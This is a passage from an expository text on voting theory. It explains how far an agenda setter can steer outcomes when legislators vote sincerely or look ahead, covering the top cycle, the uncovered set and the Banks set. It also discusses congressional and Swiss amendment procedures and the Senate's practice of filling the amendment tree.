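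They can differ under the successive procedure, where one could attach either the next proposal or the status quo to the branch that rejects x₁, and the choice may change how a sincere member votes. Miller (2009), in *Agenda trees and sincere voting*, argued that Schwartz's trees do not properly represent some common parliamentary agendas, so Schwartz's definition does not always apply. Schwartz replied that Farquharson's trees leave out real parliamentary information, and that Miller's assumptions exclude agendas that are not fixed in advance and members who vote sincerely on principle. Miller (2010), in *Agendas and Sincerity*, answered that when a vote is not between two alternatives, no evident rule determines which alternative to attach to each branch. Farquharson's trees avoid this problem and allow at least one definition of sincere voting for every agenda.

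Miller's answer is convincing about the trees, but Miller also accepts that there may be several reasonable definitions. Anyone making a claim about sincere voting under the successive procedure therefore has to specify which one they are using. The dispute affects evidence from real parliaments, since one can't call a recorded vote strategic without knowing what a sincere vote would have been, but it doesn't affect the results for voters who look ahead on a fixed agenda.

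Under Farquharson's definition, sincere voters are optimists, because each votes for the side with the best result she could hope for. Osborne shows that this optimism is sometimes justified. Suppose the alternatives lie on a line, each voter likes alternatives less the further they are from her favourite in either direction, and each vote divides the remaining alternatives into two neighbouring blocks. Then no voter can gain by voting differently if the others vote optimistically, and the Condorcet winner wins when everyone does so.

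Pliny's trial fits this result. The verdicts run from acquittal through banishment to death. If the first vote is on either acquittal or death, it separates one extreme from the other two verdicts, and sincere voting leads to banishment. Those who favour death gain by voting against their preference only when the first vote is on banishment, which separates the middle verdict from the two extremes.

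### What the model assumes

Outside such favourable cases, voters have to predict the later votes. To do this, they need to know which policy a majority prefers in each relevant pair, but not each other's full rankings. At the second vote in the four-policy example, voter 2 needs to know that w would beat x and that y would beat w.

Voters also need to know whether the others are looking ahead. Suppose voter 2 always votes sincerely, and voter 3 knows this. Voter 3 sees that if y survives the first vote, x will beat it and w will beat x. She therefore votes for z at the start, although she prefers y. Voter 1, whose favourite is z, does the same. They both vote for z again in the second vote, so it beats x. z then wins the last vote because all three voters prefer it to w. If voter 3 wrongly expects voter 2 to look ahead, she votes for y and the result is w. The same order can lead to y, z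 or w, depending on who looks ahead and what they believe about the others.

Farquharson's theory uses only how voters rank the alternatives, not how strongly they prefer one to another. Rankings are enough when each vote is a choice between two certain results. If voters are unsure about each other's preferences, they can't be sure what result their vote will lead to, and the strength of their preferences matters too.

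In the model, everyone also knows the whole agenda before the first vote, and nobody can change it later. In practice, members may formally propose an amendment only after the vote on an earlier one, though Miller notes that the others usually know it is coming. A change of plan can hurt voters who look ahead. If the supporters of w withdrew it after the second vote, voter 2 would have given up x, her favourite, to avoid a danger that no longer existed.

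Voters in the model care only about the final result, but a real legislator may vote sincerely to avoid having to explain to her constituents why she voted against a proposal they support.

Finally, the voters make no deals. In the four-policy example, voters 1 and 2 both prefer x to y, so they might agree to support x in the last two votes. But once x has beaten y, voter 1 would gain by breaking the agreement and voting for w, which she prefers to x. Voter 2 would then get her worst result, so she has good reason not to trust voter 1. An appendix to Farquharson's book sketches a theory of results that no group of voters could improve on by acting together. If a majority could make binding agreements about all its votes, this legislature would have no such result, because for each of the four policies some majority prefers another.

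## How much can the setter achieve when voters look ahead?

In the four-policy example, the order z, y, x, w gets the setter her favourite policy, w, if voters are sincere, but only her third choice, y, if they look ahead. If she knows they will look ahead, she can work back from the last vote as they do and choose a better order. Under the amendment procedure, the order x, w, z, y gets her x, her second choice.

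| Vote | Final results at stake | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x or w | x or y | x | x | w | x |
| x or z | x or y | x | x | z | x |
| x or y | x or y | x | x | y | x |

Voter 1 prefers both w and z to x, but she votes for x every time because only x can beat y, the alternative she likes least, in the last vote. The setter puts y last to keep her voting for x.

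The setter cannot obtain w under the amendment procedure, whatever order she chooses, but two orders give her w under the successive procedure. Between 1977 and 1985, theorists worked out exactly which alternatives a setter can obtain under each procedure. Their results assume that she can reorder the alternatives but not add or remove any, and that the voters know the order and the majority relation before the first vote.

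### The successive procedure and the top cycle

Voters who look ahead under the successive procedure make the same comparisons as sincere voters under the amendment procedure with the order reversed, so they reach the same outcome. The setter can lead sincere voters under the amendment procedure to any alternative in the top cycle and to no others, so she can do the same with voters who look ahead under the successive procedure. Barberà and Gerber credit this result to Miller's 1977 article.

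To find an order, the setter uses the same kind of chain of victories as she does with sincere voters, but doesn't reverse it. In the four-policy example, w beats x, x beats y and y beats z, so her order is w, x, y, z.

| Vote | Result if approved | Result if rejected | Voters who would approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve w? | w | x | 1 and 3 |
| Approve x? | x | y | 1 and 2 |
| Approve y? | y | z | 2 and 3 |

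Voters 1 and 3 approve w, and the voting ends after one ballot. All three voters prefer z to w and could get z by rejecting the other three policies in turn. But voters 2 and 3 would approve y if it came to a vote. Voters 1 and 2 would approve x to prevent that, so voters 1 and 3 approve w to prevent x. Voter 3 ranks w third and x last.

Foresight limits the setter a little under this procedure, because voters who look ahead always choose an alternative in the top cycle. Sincere voters sometimes choose one outside it, even when there is a Condorcet winner.

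### Covered and uncovered alternatives

The amendment procedure limits her more. To describe the limit, Miller introduced the covering relation in 1980. One alternative covers another if it beats that alternative and everything that alternative beats. In the four-policy example, z covers w because z beats both w and x, the only policy that w beats. Policy y also beats w but doesn't cover it, because y loses to x. The uncovered set consists of the alternatives that no other alternative covers.

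Another way to find the uncovered set is to count victories. An alternative is uncovered exactly when it beats every other alternative either directly or through one intermediate alternative. If z covers w, z beats w and everything that w beats, so w can't beat z in either way. Conversely, if w beats neither z nor anything that beats z, then z beats w and everything that w beats, so z covers w.

Jeffrey Banks turned this "two-step" principle into a calculation in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control* (1985). He records the majority relation as a table of ones and zeros, multiplies the table by itself to count the two-step chains, and adds the original table to include the direct victories. For the four policies, this gives the number of chains of one or two victories from each row to each column:

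| From | To w | To x | To y | To z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | – | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x | 1 | – | 1 | 1 |
| y | 2 | 2 | – | 1 |
| z | 1 | 2 | 1 | – |

The only zero is in the row for w, so w is the only covered policy. It belongs to the top cycle because it can still reach z in three steps, through x and y.

The uncovered set always has at least one member. An alternative with the most victories, or tied for the most, cannot be covered, because anything that covered it would beat it and everything it beats, and so would have more victories. If there is a Condorcet winner, it covers everything else and is the only uncovered alternative.

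### Why a covered alternative can't win

Under the amendment procedure, voters who look ahead never choose a covered alternative. A short proof uses the list method from the previous section, which starts at the back of the agenda and adds an alternative only if it beats everything already on the list.

Suppose a wins and b covers a. Since a was the last to join the list, it beats everything else on it. Since b beats a, b can't be on the list. But b also beats everything that a beats, so b beats every alternative on the list and would have joined when its turn came, whatever the list contained at that point. This is a contradiction, so no covered alternative can win.

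In the four-policy example, w can't win. It can join the list only if the list is empty or contains only x. Policy z beats both w and x, so if z's turn had come before w's, z would already be on the list and would keep w off. If w does join, z's turn therefore comes later, and z joins then unless y has already joined. Either way, another policy joins after w, and only the last policy to join can win.

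### Chains and the Banks set

Miller had found a limit on what the setter can obtain, but he had not shown that she can obtain everything within it. Banks identified exactly which alternatives she can obtain. A chain is a group of alternatives that can be ranked so that each beats every one below it by majority preference. An alternative is attainable under the amendment procedure if and only if it is at the top of a chain and no alternative outside the chain beats every member. The attainable alternatives make up the Banks set.

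| Chain, from top to bottom | Outside policies that beat every member | Does this chain make its top policy attainable? |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | none | yes |
| y, z, w | none | yes |
| z, w, x | none | yes |
| w, x | z | no |
| w | y and z | no |

The last two rows contain all the chains with w at the top. The Banks set is therefore x, y and z, the same as the uncovered set.

The proof uses the list method in both directions. For any agenda, the list is a chain, because each new member beats all the earlier ones. Every alternative left off the list lost to something on it, so none of them beats every member of the list. The winner is therefore in the Banks set.

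Conversely, the setter can make the top member of a chain win if no alternative outside the chain beats every member. The setter puts the outside alternatives first on the agenda, followed by the chain's members from top to bottom. The list method then adds the whole chain to the list before it considers the other alternatives. Each of those loses to at least one member of the chain and stays off the list, so the top member wins.

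Barberà and Gerber give a more intuitive version of the condition. The alternatives that beat the setter's choice are threats to it. For each threat, she needs a blocker, an alternative that beats the threat but loses to her choice. In the example, w and z threaten x, and y blocks both. If the setter wants w, she can use x to block y, but nothing that w beats can block z.

An alternative is uncovered if every threat to it has a blocker. To be in the Banks set, it also needs blockers that form a chain, so that the setter can put them in order. Miller, Grofman and Feld (1990), in *The structure of the Banks set*, report that the uncovered set and the Banks set are always the same if the top cycle has six members or fewer, but can differ if it has seven.

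Banks illustrated the difference with nine alternatives, and a simpler version with seven shows the same problem. Suppose that a beats b₁, b₂ and b₃ but loses to c₁, c₂ and c₃. The other relevant victories are as follows:

- b₁ beats b₂, b₂ beats b₃, and b₃ beats b₁.
- c₁ beats b₁ and b₂ but loses to b₃.
- c₂ beats b₂ and b₃ but loses to b₁.
- c₃ beats b₃ and b₁ but loses to b₂.

Each threat has a blocker, so a is uncovered. But the three blockers form a cycle, so a chain with a at the top can contain at most two of them. Whichever two it contains, one threat beats both of them and a, so a can't win under any order. If the majority preference between b₃ and b₁ were reversed, the three blockers would form a chain and the setter could obtain a. The setter's power can therefore depend on which of two alternatives a majority prefers, even when she has no interest in passing either.

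### How much choice remains

The setter can influence the result whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Every alternative then loses to at least one other, so we can start a chain with any alternative and place one that beats it on top. We then keep adding alternatives that beat everything below them until none are left to add. The top of the finished chain is in the Banks set and beats the alternative at the bottom. Every alternative therefore loses to some member of the Banks set. This includes the members themselves, so the set must have at least three.

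So whatever outcome the setter obtains, a majority would prefer another that she could have produced with a different order. Miller and colleagues prove the stronger result that a single majority cycle includes every member of the Banks set and no other alternatives.

When voters look ahead, a Condorcet winner always wins, so the two procedures give the setter power in the same cases, but not always the same amount. The Banks set is contained in the uncovered set, which is contained in the top cycle, so the setter can obtain every outcome under the successive procedure that she can under the amendment procedure, and sometimes more. Barberà and Gerber show that this ranking also holds under other quotas.

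They explain the difference by looking at the first alternative on the agenda. Under the successive procedure, it needs to beat only the result that would follow if the voters rejected it, and the setter can arrange the rest of the agenda so that this result is weak. Under the amendment procedure, it must beat every alternative on the list that the rest of the agenda produces.

With a top cycle of three alternatives, the setter can obtain any of the three under either procedure. With four, she can always obtain exactly one more alternative under the successive procedure than under the amendment procedure. This is because each of the four must beat at least one of the others and lose to at least one. Checking the six pairs shows that only one pattern of victories allows this, up to relabeling the alternatives. This is the pattern in the four-policy example, where one alternative is covered.

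In that example, when the voters look ahead, y wins in 12 of the 24 orders under the amendment procedure, and x and z win in six each. Under the successive procedure, y wins in ten, x and z in six each, and w in two. The setter's favourite is w, so she can get it only under the successive procedure.

### Results that every voter would reject

An alternative is Pareto-dominated if there is another available alternative that every voter prefers to it. A setter who uses the successive procedure can sometimes obtain a Pareto-dominated alternative, as in the example where w wins even though every voter prefers z. Under the amendment procedure, voters who look ahead never choose one. If every voter prefers b to a, then b beats a. It also beats every alternative that a beats, because each voter in the majority that prefers a to that alternative also prefers b to it. So b covers a, and a can't win.

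The top cycle can therefore contain results that no voter would prefer to the best available alternative. Han and Deemen trace this observation to a 1977 article by Deb and give it as one reason for developing the uncovered set. Another reason is that the top cycle may contain every alternative.

The amendment procedure does more than exclude unanimously rejected alternatives. Suppose three voters have these preferences:

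- Voter 1: w, x, y, z
- Voter 2: y, z, w, x
- Voter 3: z, x, y, w

Every pair of policies has the same majority winner as in the four-policy example, so z still covers w. The setter can't obtain w under the amendment procedure, even though w is now voter 1's favourite. She can still obtain it under the successive procedure. Some voters now gain from the setter's extra power, so the voters would no longer all agree on which procedure to use.

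### The effect of place on the agenda

Foresight turns a late place from an advantage into a disadvantage. Under the amendment procedure, the last alternative starts the list, so it wins only if nothing beats it, which makes it a Condorcet winner. The following table counts how often a policy wins from each place in the 24 possible orders of the four-policy example:

| Place on the agenda | Amendment, sincere voters | Amendment, voters look ahead | Successive, voters look ahead |
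|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 8 | 18 |
| Second | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Third | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Last | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When voters look ahead, moving a winning alternative earlier in the order never makes it lose. The setter can therefore obtain any attainable alternative by putting it first and choosing a suitable order for the rest. Putting an alternative first does not guarantee that it wins, since policy w loses from first place under the amendment procedure however the others are ordered.

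The last place is bad for the alternative that occupies it, but it gives the setter a way to remove others. An alternative that loses to the last one can never join the list. The contest is then only among the alternatives that beat the last one, and the setter can obtain exactly the Banks set of this smaller group. In the four-policy example, no policy loses to more than two others, so the smaller group can't contain a cycle. The last place alone settles the result:

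| Last policy | Policies that beat it | Result under every order of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| w | y and z | y |
| x | w and z | z |
| y | x | x |
| z | y | y |

In this example, the setter can affect the result only by choosing which policy comes last. If the rules put the status quo last, she would have no power over the result. With a longer list she might still have some power, but only if at least three alternatives beat the status quo and none of them beats all the others in that group.

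When members look ahead, a status quo that comes last loses much of its protection, because it then has to beat every other alternative on the agenda. In Rasch's parliament with three groups, for example, the status quo survives if members vote sincerely but not if they look ahead.

### Policies in two dimensions

When policies vary in two or more dimensions, the top cycle usually contains every possible policy. The uncovered set is much smaller. It contains no Pareto-dominated policies, so if voters prefer policies closer to their ideals, it lies within the area that their ideal policies enclose. In the earlier example of two budgets, this area is the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10).

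The yolk, whose radius is r, gives another limit. Feld and colleagues showed that one majority vote can move the result at most 2r further from the yolk's centre. An uncovered policy beats the centre either directly or through one other policy, so it is at most two such moves away and must lie within 4r of the centre. McKelvey established this bound in the 1980s, and *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and colleagues, 1987) used a computer calculation to reduce it to 3.7r.

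With three voters, the exact boundary of the uncovered set is known. A voter's ideal policy is uncovered only if the triangle formed by the three ideal policies has an angle of at least 60 degrees at that corner. In the budget example, the angle is 90 degrees at A's ideal and 45 degrees at the other two, so the uncovered set is the whole triangle except for small areas near B's and C's ideals. For example, if the second budget stays unchanged, uncovered policies add at most about 8.9 to the first, while B wants to add 10.

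The uncovered set can therefore be small or large compared with the range of opinion. If an unbeaten policy exists, it is the only uncovered one. If three voters' ideals form an equilateral triangle, the whole triangle is uncovered. The same can happen in a large legislature if its members form three tight groups that are equally far apart. But Feld, Grofman and Miller (1988) found in *Centripetal forces in spatial voting* that the yolk is small under many plausible conditions. When it is small, voters' foresight keeps the results near the centre.

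McKelvey argued in *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice* (1986) that the uncovered set contains the outcomes of two-candidate competition in a large electorate, cooperation in small committees, and sophisticated voting in a legislature where the members' own choices determine the agenda. If so, the choice between these institutions may matter less than one would expect.

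A setter who alone decides which policies go on the agenda has more freedom. Shepsle and Weingast showed in 1984 that if she announces the whole agenda in advance, she can't obtain a policy that the status quo covers. But she may obtain a policy covered by one she left off the agenda. In the budget example, suppose the status quo is (3, 3) and the order is (6, −5), (3, 3), (6, 6).

Members B and C prefer (6, 6) to the status quo, so the status quo would lose to it in the last vote. Members A and B prefer (6, −5) to (6, 6), so (6, −5) would win the last vote. A and B therefore choose (6, −5) in the first vote, although A likes the status quo much better. All three members prefer (6, 0) to (6, −5), but the setter has left (6, 0) off the agenda. The guarantee against Pareto-dominated results covers only the alternatives the legislature can vote on.

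Four sincere votes led this committee to (−13, 3). Voters with foresight still won't choose that policy if the agenda includes (3, 3), because all three prefer (3, 3). More generally, the result must either beat the status quo or beat another policy that does, so it can be at most 4r further from the centre than the status quo, however many proposals the agenda contains. If the status quo comes last, the result must beat it directly, and the limit falls to 2r.

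### Long lists and random majorities

*Choosing from a Large Tournament*, by Fey, uses a very different model, in which a fair coin toss determines which of any two alternatives beats the other. He proved that, as the number of alternatives grows, the probability that the Banks set contains all of them approaches 1. When it does, the uncovered set and the top cycle also contain all of them, so a setter could obtain any alternative under either procedure.

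The proof starts with one alternative, a, from a list of n, which beats about half of the others. Among those, the setter can find many separate chains, each with roughly log₂ n members. To spoil a chain, a threat to a must beat every member, which happens with probability of order 1/n. There are about n/2 threats, so there is a reasonable chance that none of them spoils a given chain. The number of separate chains grows roughly as n/log n, so as the list gets longer it becomes extremely unlikely that every chain fails for a, or for any other alternative in the list.

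This theorem is of little use for short agendas. With four alternatives, for example, the Banks set never contains all four. The model also decides each majority contest by a coin toss instead of deriving the result from voters' preferences, so c has an even chance of beating a even if a beats b and b beats c. In a real electorate, each voter has a consistent ranking, and many voters may judge the alternatives by similar standards, so a is more likely to beat c.

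Saile and Suksompong (2019), in *Robust bounds on choosing from large tournaments*, relaxed the model by letting the chances of winning differ from pair to pair, so that strong alternatives usually beat weak ones. The uncovered set still almost certainly contains every alternative in a long list of n, provided that the lowest probability of victory in any pair shrinks more slowly than √(log n/n) as n grows. For the top cycle, it only has to shrink more slowly than 1/n. But they still assumed that the results for different pairs are independent.

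Results based on voters' rankings differ from those of the coin-toss model. In *On the Discriminative Power of Tournament Solutions*, Felix Brandt and Hans Georg Seedig (2016) examined eleven ways of selecting the best alternatives from a majority relation, using empirical data and several models of how preferences form. Most of the methods excluded far more alternatives than the coin-toss model predicts. Fey also notes that large random tournaments almost never fit the spatial model, in which the uncovered set can be small. The amendment procedure alone doesn't keep the setter's choice narrow; that depends mainly on how far voters' preferences agree or balance each other.

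### Finding out what is attainable

A setter who wants a particular alternative has to know whether it is in the Banks set, which can be hard to determine when the list is long. Woeginger (2003) proved in *Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize* that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed chain is easy to check, but nobody has found a method that quickly settles every large case, and such a method would also lead to quick solutions for thousands of other problems that have none so far. The difficulty is that there are many possible chains, and if one fails, another with the same alternative at the top may still succeed.

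Finding some member of the Banks set, by contrast, is easy. The setter can start with any alternative and keep adding others that beat every alternative already in the chain, until none is left. *A note on "Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize"* (Hudry, 2004) shows that the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the table of majority results. But the alternative she finds this way, though it can win, may not be the one she wants.

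The uncovered set and the top cycle are also easy to compute, and they are often enough to determine whether the setter can get the alternative she wants. If it is covered, it can't win. If it is uncovered, she can use a shortcut from Banks and find the top cycle within the uncovered set. An alternative outside this smaller cycle can't win, and if the cycle has four or fewer members, it is the Banks set. The setter has to search through chains only when the cycle has five or more.

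## Do real legislative agendas give the setter more room?

When voters look ahead, the amendment procedure limits a setter to the Banks set, so she can never obtain a covered alternative such as w in the four-policy example. This limit helps a legislature only if it uses the amendment procedure, and Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz argued in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* that Congress often does not. Earlier theorists had concluded that foresight greatly reduces a setter's power, but they had considered only that procedure. When Ordeshook and Schwartz included every form of agenda in common parliamentary use, they found that the setter had more influence, even over strategic voters.

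The setter's influence is still limited. Miller shows that voters who look ahead choose an alternative in the top cycle under any voting tree, provided that a simple majority decides each vote. As one works back from the final votes, a member of the top cycle can be replaced only by another member, because no alternative outside the top cycle beats one inside it. The successive procedure already lets a setter obtain any alternative in the top cycle, so no other tree can give her more. It remains an open question whether the agendas used in Congress restrict her to the smaller set of outcomes she can obtain under the amendment procedure.

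### How the amendments shape the tree

Congress follows the textbook amendment procedure when one member amends the bill, another amends that amendment, and so on. The votes run in the reverse order of the proposals, with the status quo last.

The tree is different if two amendments conflict, so that the bill cannot contain both. Horan explains that Congress must then vote on the first amendment before anyone can propose the second, and cannot take up the second if the first passes.

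```
Adopt the first amendment?
├── yes:  bill with first amendment, or status quo?
└── no:   Adopt the second amendment?
          ├── yes:  bill with second amendment, or status quo?
          └── no:   original bill, or status quo?
```

Members choose a version of the bill by the successive procedure and then vote between it and the status quo, as under the amendment procedure. In an earlier draft, Horan traces this mixed form to Ordeshook and Schwartz.

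Voters who look ahead treat a vote for a version that would lose to the status quo as a vote for the status quo. The versions that would beat the status quo compete as they would under the successive procedure. A setter who controls the order of the versions can therefore obtain any member of the top cycle within this group. If the amendments stacked up instead, she could obtain only members of the group's Banks set. These two sets can differ only if the group has at least four members. Two conflicting amendments produce only three versions of the bill, but a third adds a fourth version, which is enough for the sets to differ.

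Suppose the original bill is z, and three conflicting amendments would turn it into w, x or y. Voters rank these four versions as in the four-policy example, and all of them like the status quo, q, least. So in majority votes, w beats x, x beats y, y beats both z and w, and z beats both w and x. The letter after each arrow is the policy that wins if voting reaches that point.

```
Adopt the amendment that gives w?  → w
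├── yes:  w or q?  → w
└── no:   Adopt the amendment that gives x?  → x
          ├── yes:  x or q?  → x
          └── no:   Adopt the amendment that gives y?  → y
                    ├── yes:  y or q?  → y
                    └── no:   z or q?  → z
```

Voters 1 and 3 adopt the first amendment because rejecting it would lead to x, and all three voters then pass the amended bill. The result is w, although every voter prefers the original bill. With stacked amendments, no order could have produced w.

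A setter who wants w would be mistaken to introduce it as the bill, because the original bill comes last among the versions and could win here only by beating all the others. She does better to let someone introduce z, which everyone prefers to w, and then move w as the first amendment.

### Compatible amendments and substitute bills

Amendments are often compatible. Two compatible amendments produce four versions of a bill: with both, with only the first, with only the second, and with neither. Members need two votes to choose a version and a third to compare it with the status quo. Each further compatible amendment doubles the number of versions but adds only one vote.

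Horan's example of an association voting on two new bylaws, one at a time, has the same structure without the final vote. Suppose the four policies correspond to the following combinations:

- both bylaws: w
- only the first: z
- only the second: x
- neither: y

If members vote on the first bylaw first, adopting it leads to z, which would beat w, and rejecting it leads to x, which would beat y. A majority prefers z to x, so members adopt the first bylaw and reject the second. If they vote on the second bylaw first, adopting it leads to w and rejecting it leads to y. A majority prefers y to w, so they adopt neither bylaw. The setter can therefore obtain z or y by choosing the order, but cannot obtain w or x. To win under this tree, a combination must beat two of the others, and w and x each beat only one.

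Congress can also consider two complete texts in parallel. The Congressional Research Service report *The Amending Process in the House of Representatives* describes an "amendment in the nature of a substitute", which replaces the whole text of a bill. If members propose amendments to both the bill and its substitute, they vote first on the amendment to the bill, then on the amendment to the substitute. They next choose between the two texts, and finally vote between the winner and the status quo.

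Banks analysed a similar procedure, without the final comparison, in *Equilibrium Outcomes in Two-Stage Amendment Procedures* (1989). He found that alternatives considered in the second stage win more easily, because voters by then know which alternative survived the first stage and can defeat it with any second-stage alternative that beats it. A first-stage alternative therefore has to beat every second-stage alternative to win, while a second-stage alternative can win without beating every first-stage one. The four policies can be divided into a first and a second pair in six ways. A second-stage policy wins in four of these and a first-stage policy in two.

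The next table compares the forms, assuming that all voters look ahead and rank the status quo last, and that the setter can choose each policy's place in the tree.

| How the proposals are related | Versions the setter can obtain |
|---|---|
| Each amends the one before | x, y, z |
| Three conflicting amendments to one bill | w, x, y, z |
| Two compatible amendments to one bill | y, z |
| A bill and a substitute, each with one amendment | y, z |

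Ordeshook and Schwartz were therefore right that the amendment procedure's limits on the setter do not carry over to Congress, but departures from that procedure do not always help her. In this example, she gains only from conflicting amendments. Whether two amendments conflict depends on their wording, and a presiding officer does not write them. A party leader who coordinates the drafting has more influence, because she can arrange for two amendments to rewrite the same paragraph in different ways.

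### The Swiss rule

The Swiss rule pairs the most similar proposals first. In Horan's example, four proposals lie on a line and the two in the middle are the closest, so they face each other first. The winner then faces the outer proposal next to it, and the winner of that vote faces the remaining proposal.

Suppose the four policies lie in the order y, w, z, x. The first vote is then between w and z.

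```
w or z?  → w
├── w wins:  w or y?  → w
│            ├── w wins:  w or x?  → w
│            └── y wins:  y or x?  → x
└── z wins:  z or x?  → x
             ├── z wins:  z or y?  → y
             └── x wins:  x or y?  → x
```

All three voters prefer z to w, but w wins the first vote if they look ahead. Voters 1 and 3 see that a win for z would lead to x, which they both like less than w. They support w again at the second vote because a win for y would also lead to x. So the Swiss rule can produce a covered alternative, and even one that every voter likes less than another proposal on the list.

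Sincere voters would have chosen z in the first vote, kept it against x, and then replaced it with y. A majority prefers y to w, so foresight has led to a result that a majority likes less, which cannot happen under the amendment procedure.

The four policies can be placed on the line in 24 ways. Policy y wins in 12 of them, z in six, x in four and w in two. The two middle proposals win in 18 cases and the two outer ones in the other six. When voters look ahead, a proposal therefore benefits from being similar enough to another to be included in the first vote.

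The rule leaves a presiding officer less freedom than these counts might suggest, because the content of the proposals is supposed to determine the order. Members can still disagree about which proposals differ least, especially if the proposals differ in more than one respect. The example also depends on voters who do not judge policies by their place on this line, such as voter 2, whose top two choices, x and y, are at opposite ends. If every voter preferred proposals closer to her favourite, there would be a Condorcet winner, as Black proved, and it would win.

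### Two features that most agendas share

Horan looked for structural features that would allow general results about all these agendas. At any vote, some alternatives are at risk because one of the two answers would eliminate them. The others are safe because they remain possible whichever answer wins.

An agenda is history-independent if the next question depends only on which alternatives remain, not on the earlier votes that led to them. Procedural motions can violate this condition. In some legislatures, for example, a member can move to vote on the parts of a bill separately. If the motion fails, the same results remain possible, but nobody can make the motion again, so the next question must be different.

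An agenda is persistent if members finish with the alternatives that are at risk before they threaten the safe ones. More exactly, if some alternatives are safe in a vote, then however the voting goes, that vote or a later one must have an answer that leaves exactly those alternatives. With two conflicting amendments, the status quo is safe until the last vote, in which one answer leaves only the status quo. Considering a bill and a substitute in parallel breaks the condition because members vote on the bill's amendment and then turn to the substitute's before deciding what to do with the bill.

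Horan calls an agenda "simple" if it has both features. The amendment and successive procedures are simple, and so are the agendas for conflicting amendments, compatible amendments and bylaws, and the Swiss example. According to Horan, the exceptions in practice seem to be agendas with procedural questions and those with substitute bills.

Under a simple agenda, the winner still wins if it rises in one voter's ranking and nothing else changes. Horan constructs an agenda that is not simple, in which an alternative wins even though it would lose a direct vote to one rival. If voters change their minds so that it beats that rival too, it no longer wins. Agendas with a bill and a substitute are not simple either, but he shows that the usual form, with one amendment to each, does not have this defect.

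### Which decision rules simple agendas produce

A decision rule gives a result for every combination of voters' preferences and every set of available alternatives. Horan's first theorem covers voters who look ahead. It shows that some simple agenda produces a rule if and only if the rule meets two conditions:

- Issue splitting: Any set of two or more alternatives divides into two smaller sets, which may overlap but which together contain every alternative. Whatever the voters' preferences, the result for the whole set is the majority's choice between the results for the two smaller sets.
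- Independence of losing alternatives: Removing an alternative that loses to each of the others never changes the result.

The formulas for the two textbook procedures already split the alternatives in this way. The successive procedure separates x₁ from the rest, while the amendment procedure puts x₁ in one set, x₂ in the other, and the later alternatives in both. The independence condition holds for every majority agenda, simple or not, because voters who look ahead can disregard an alternative that would lose any final vote.

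The theorem also shows that no two simple agendas produce the same rule. An observer who knew the results for cycles of three alternatives could reconstruct the whole tree. Under the successive procedure, the first of the three alternatives wins whichever way the cycle runs. Under the amendment procedure, the winner is whichever of the first two would lose to the other in a direct contest. For example, if a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, a majority votes for b over a in the opening vote because a would go on to lose to c.

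A procedural vote can produce a pattern of outcomes that no simple agenda can match. Horan's *Agendas with Priority*, an earlier version of this work, has a tree where voters first decide whether to limit the choice to a and b. If they decline, they choose between b and a later contest between a and c. In a cycle, the result is always the winner of the direct contest between a and b. No way of splitting the three alternatives gives this result for both directions of the cycle.

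Jose Apesteguia, Miguel Ballester and Yusufcan Masatlioglu had already used decision rules to characterise the amendment and successive procedures in 2014. They use the same independence condition under another name, but their counterpart to issue splitting, division consistency, is stricter. As Horan explains, it requires that the two smaller sets have no alternative in common and that the same division work for every subset of the alternatives. He proves that the second requirement follows from his own two conditions, so the important difference is whether the sets may overlap. Unlike the successive procedure, the amendment procedure needs them to overlap, because each alternative after the first two has to face whichever of those two survives.

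### Alternatives that can win only as Condorcet winners

Horan's other characterisations depend on which alternatives an agenda marginalises. An alternative is marginalised if it can win only by beating every other alternative. For any set of three or more alternatives, the amendment procedure marginalises exactly one and the successive procedure exactly two. His second theorem shows that no other simple agenda has either pattern.

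| Agenda | Alternatives that can win only as Condorcet winners |
|---|---|
| Amendment procedure | the last |
| Successive procedure | the last two |
| Conflicting or compatible amendments, then the status quo | the status quo |
| Two bylaws, one at a time | none |
| Swiss rule with four proposals, as above | none |

The third theorem is about priority agendas, which rank the alternatives and always put the highest remaining one at stake. If that alternative loses the vote, it drops out. If it wins, one or more of the alternatives ranked next drop out. A win eliminates only the next alternative under the amendment procedure and all the others under the successive procedure. The agenda for conflicting amendments lies between these two. Horan proves that priority agendas are exactly those simple agendas that marginalise at least one alternative in every set. In an earlier draft, he shows that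 their possible results range between the Banks set and the top cycle.

The fourth theorem is about convex agendas, which arrange the alternatives on a line so that the ones still possible at any vote form an unbroken stretch. Horan relates them to the European custom of voting on extreme proposals first. They include the successive procedure and the Swiss example, but not the amendment procedure with four or more alternatives. A convex agenda need not marginalise any alternative. If it does marginalise one in a set of four or more, another alternative can win even though the marginalised one would beat it in a direct vote.

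This distinction matters for the status quo. Congressional agendas and successive agendas that end with the status quo both marginalise it, but only the final vote in Congress ensures that a majority prefers any new law to the old one. Under the successive procedure, voters with foresight chose w when the order was w, x, y, z. If z had been the status quo, they would have replaced it with a policy that all three voters liked less.

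Every simple agenda with four or fewer alternatives is a priority agenda, a convex agenda or both. But an ordinary bill with two compatible amendments produces five alternatives: the status quo, the bill alone, the bill with either amendment, and the bill with both. The resulting agenda is neither priority nor convex.

### The Senate's amendment tree

In all these models, the alternatives reach the agenda, and the setter can influence only the order or form of the votes. But the majority leader of the US Senate can often keep rival proposals off the agenda. *How Filling the Amendment Tree Closed the Senate Floor* (Legislative Procedure, 2026) explains how.

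The Senate's amendment tree is a diagram of the amendments that can be pending at the same time. It shows places for proposals, whereas a voting tree shows the possible courses of voting. The Senate has four of these trees, and the form of the first amendment offered determines which one applies. The trees follow from a few principles in the chamber's precedents. For example, senators may amend an amendment, but may not amend the amendment to an amendment. They must also have a chance to amend a passage before the Senate votes on inserting or striking it.

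By custom, the presiding officer calls on the majority leader before any other senator. The leader uses this priority to offer one amendment after another until every place on the tree is full. Nobody can then offer another amendment unless all the senators present agree. Leaders of both parties have used this tactic.

Suppose 55 of the 100 senators prefer an amended bill to both the original bill and the status quo. The amended bill is a Condorcet winner, so voters who look ahead would choose it under any order of majority votes. A leader who prefers the original bill can still defeat the amended one by filling the tree, if enough of those 55 senators would rather pass the original than pass nothing.

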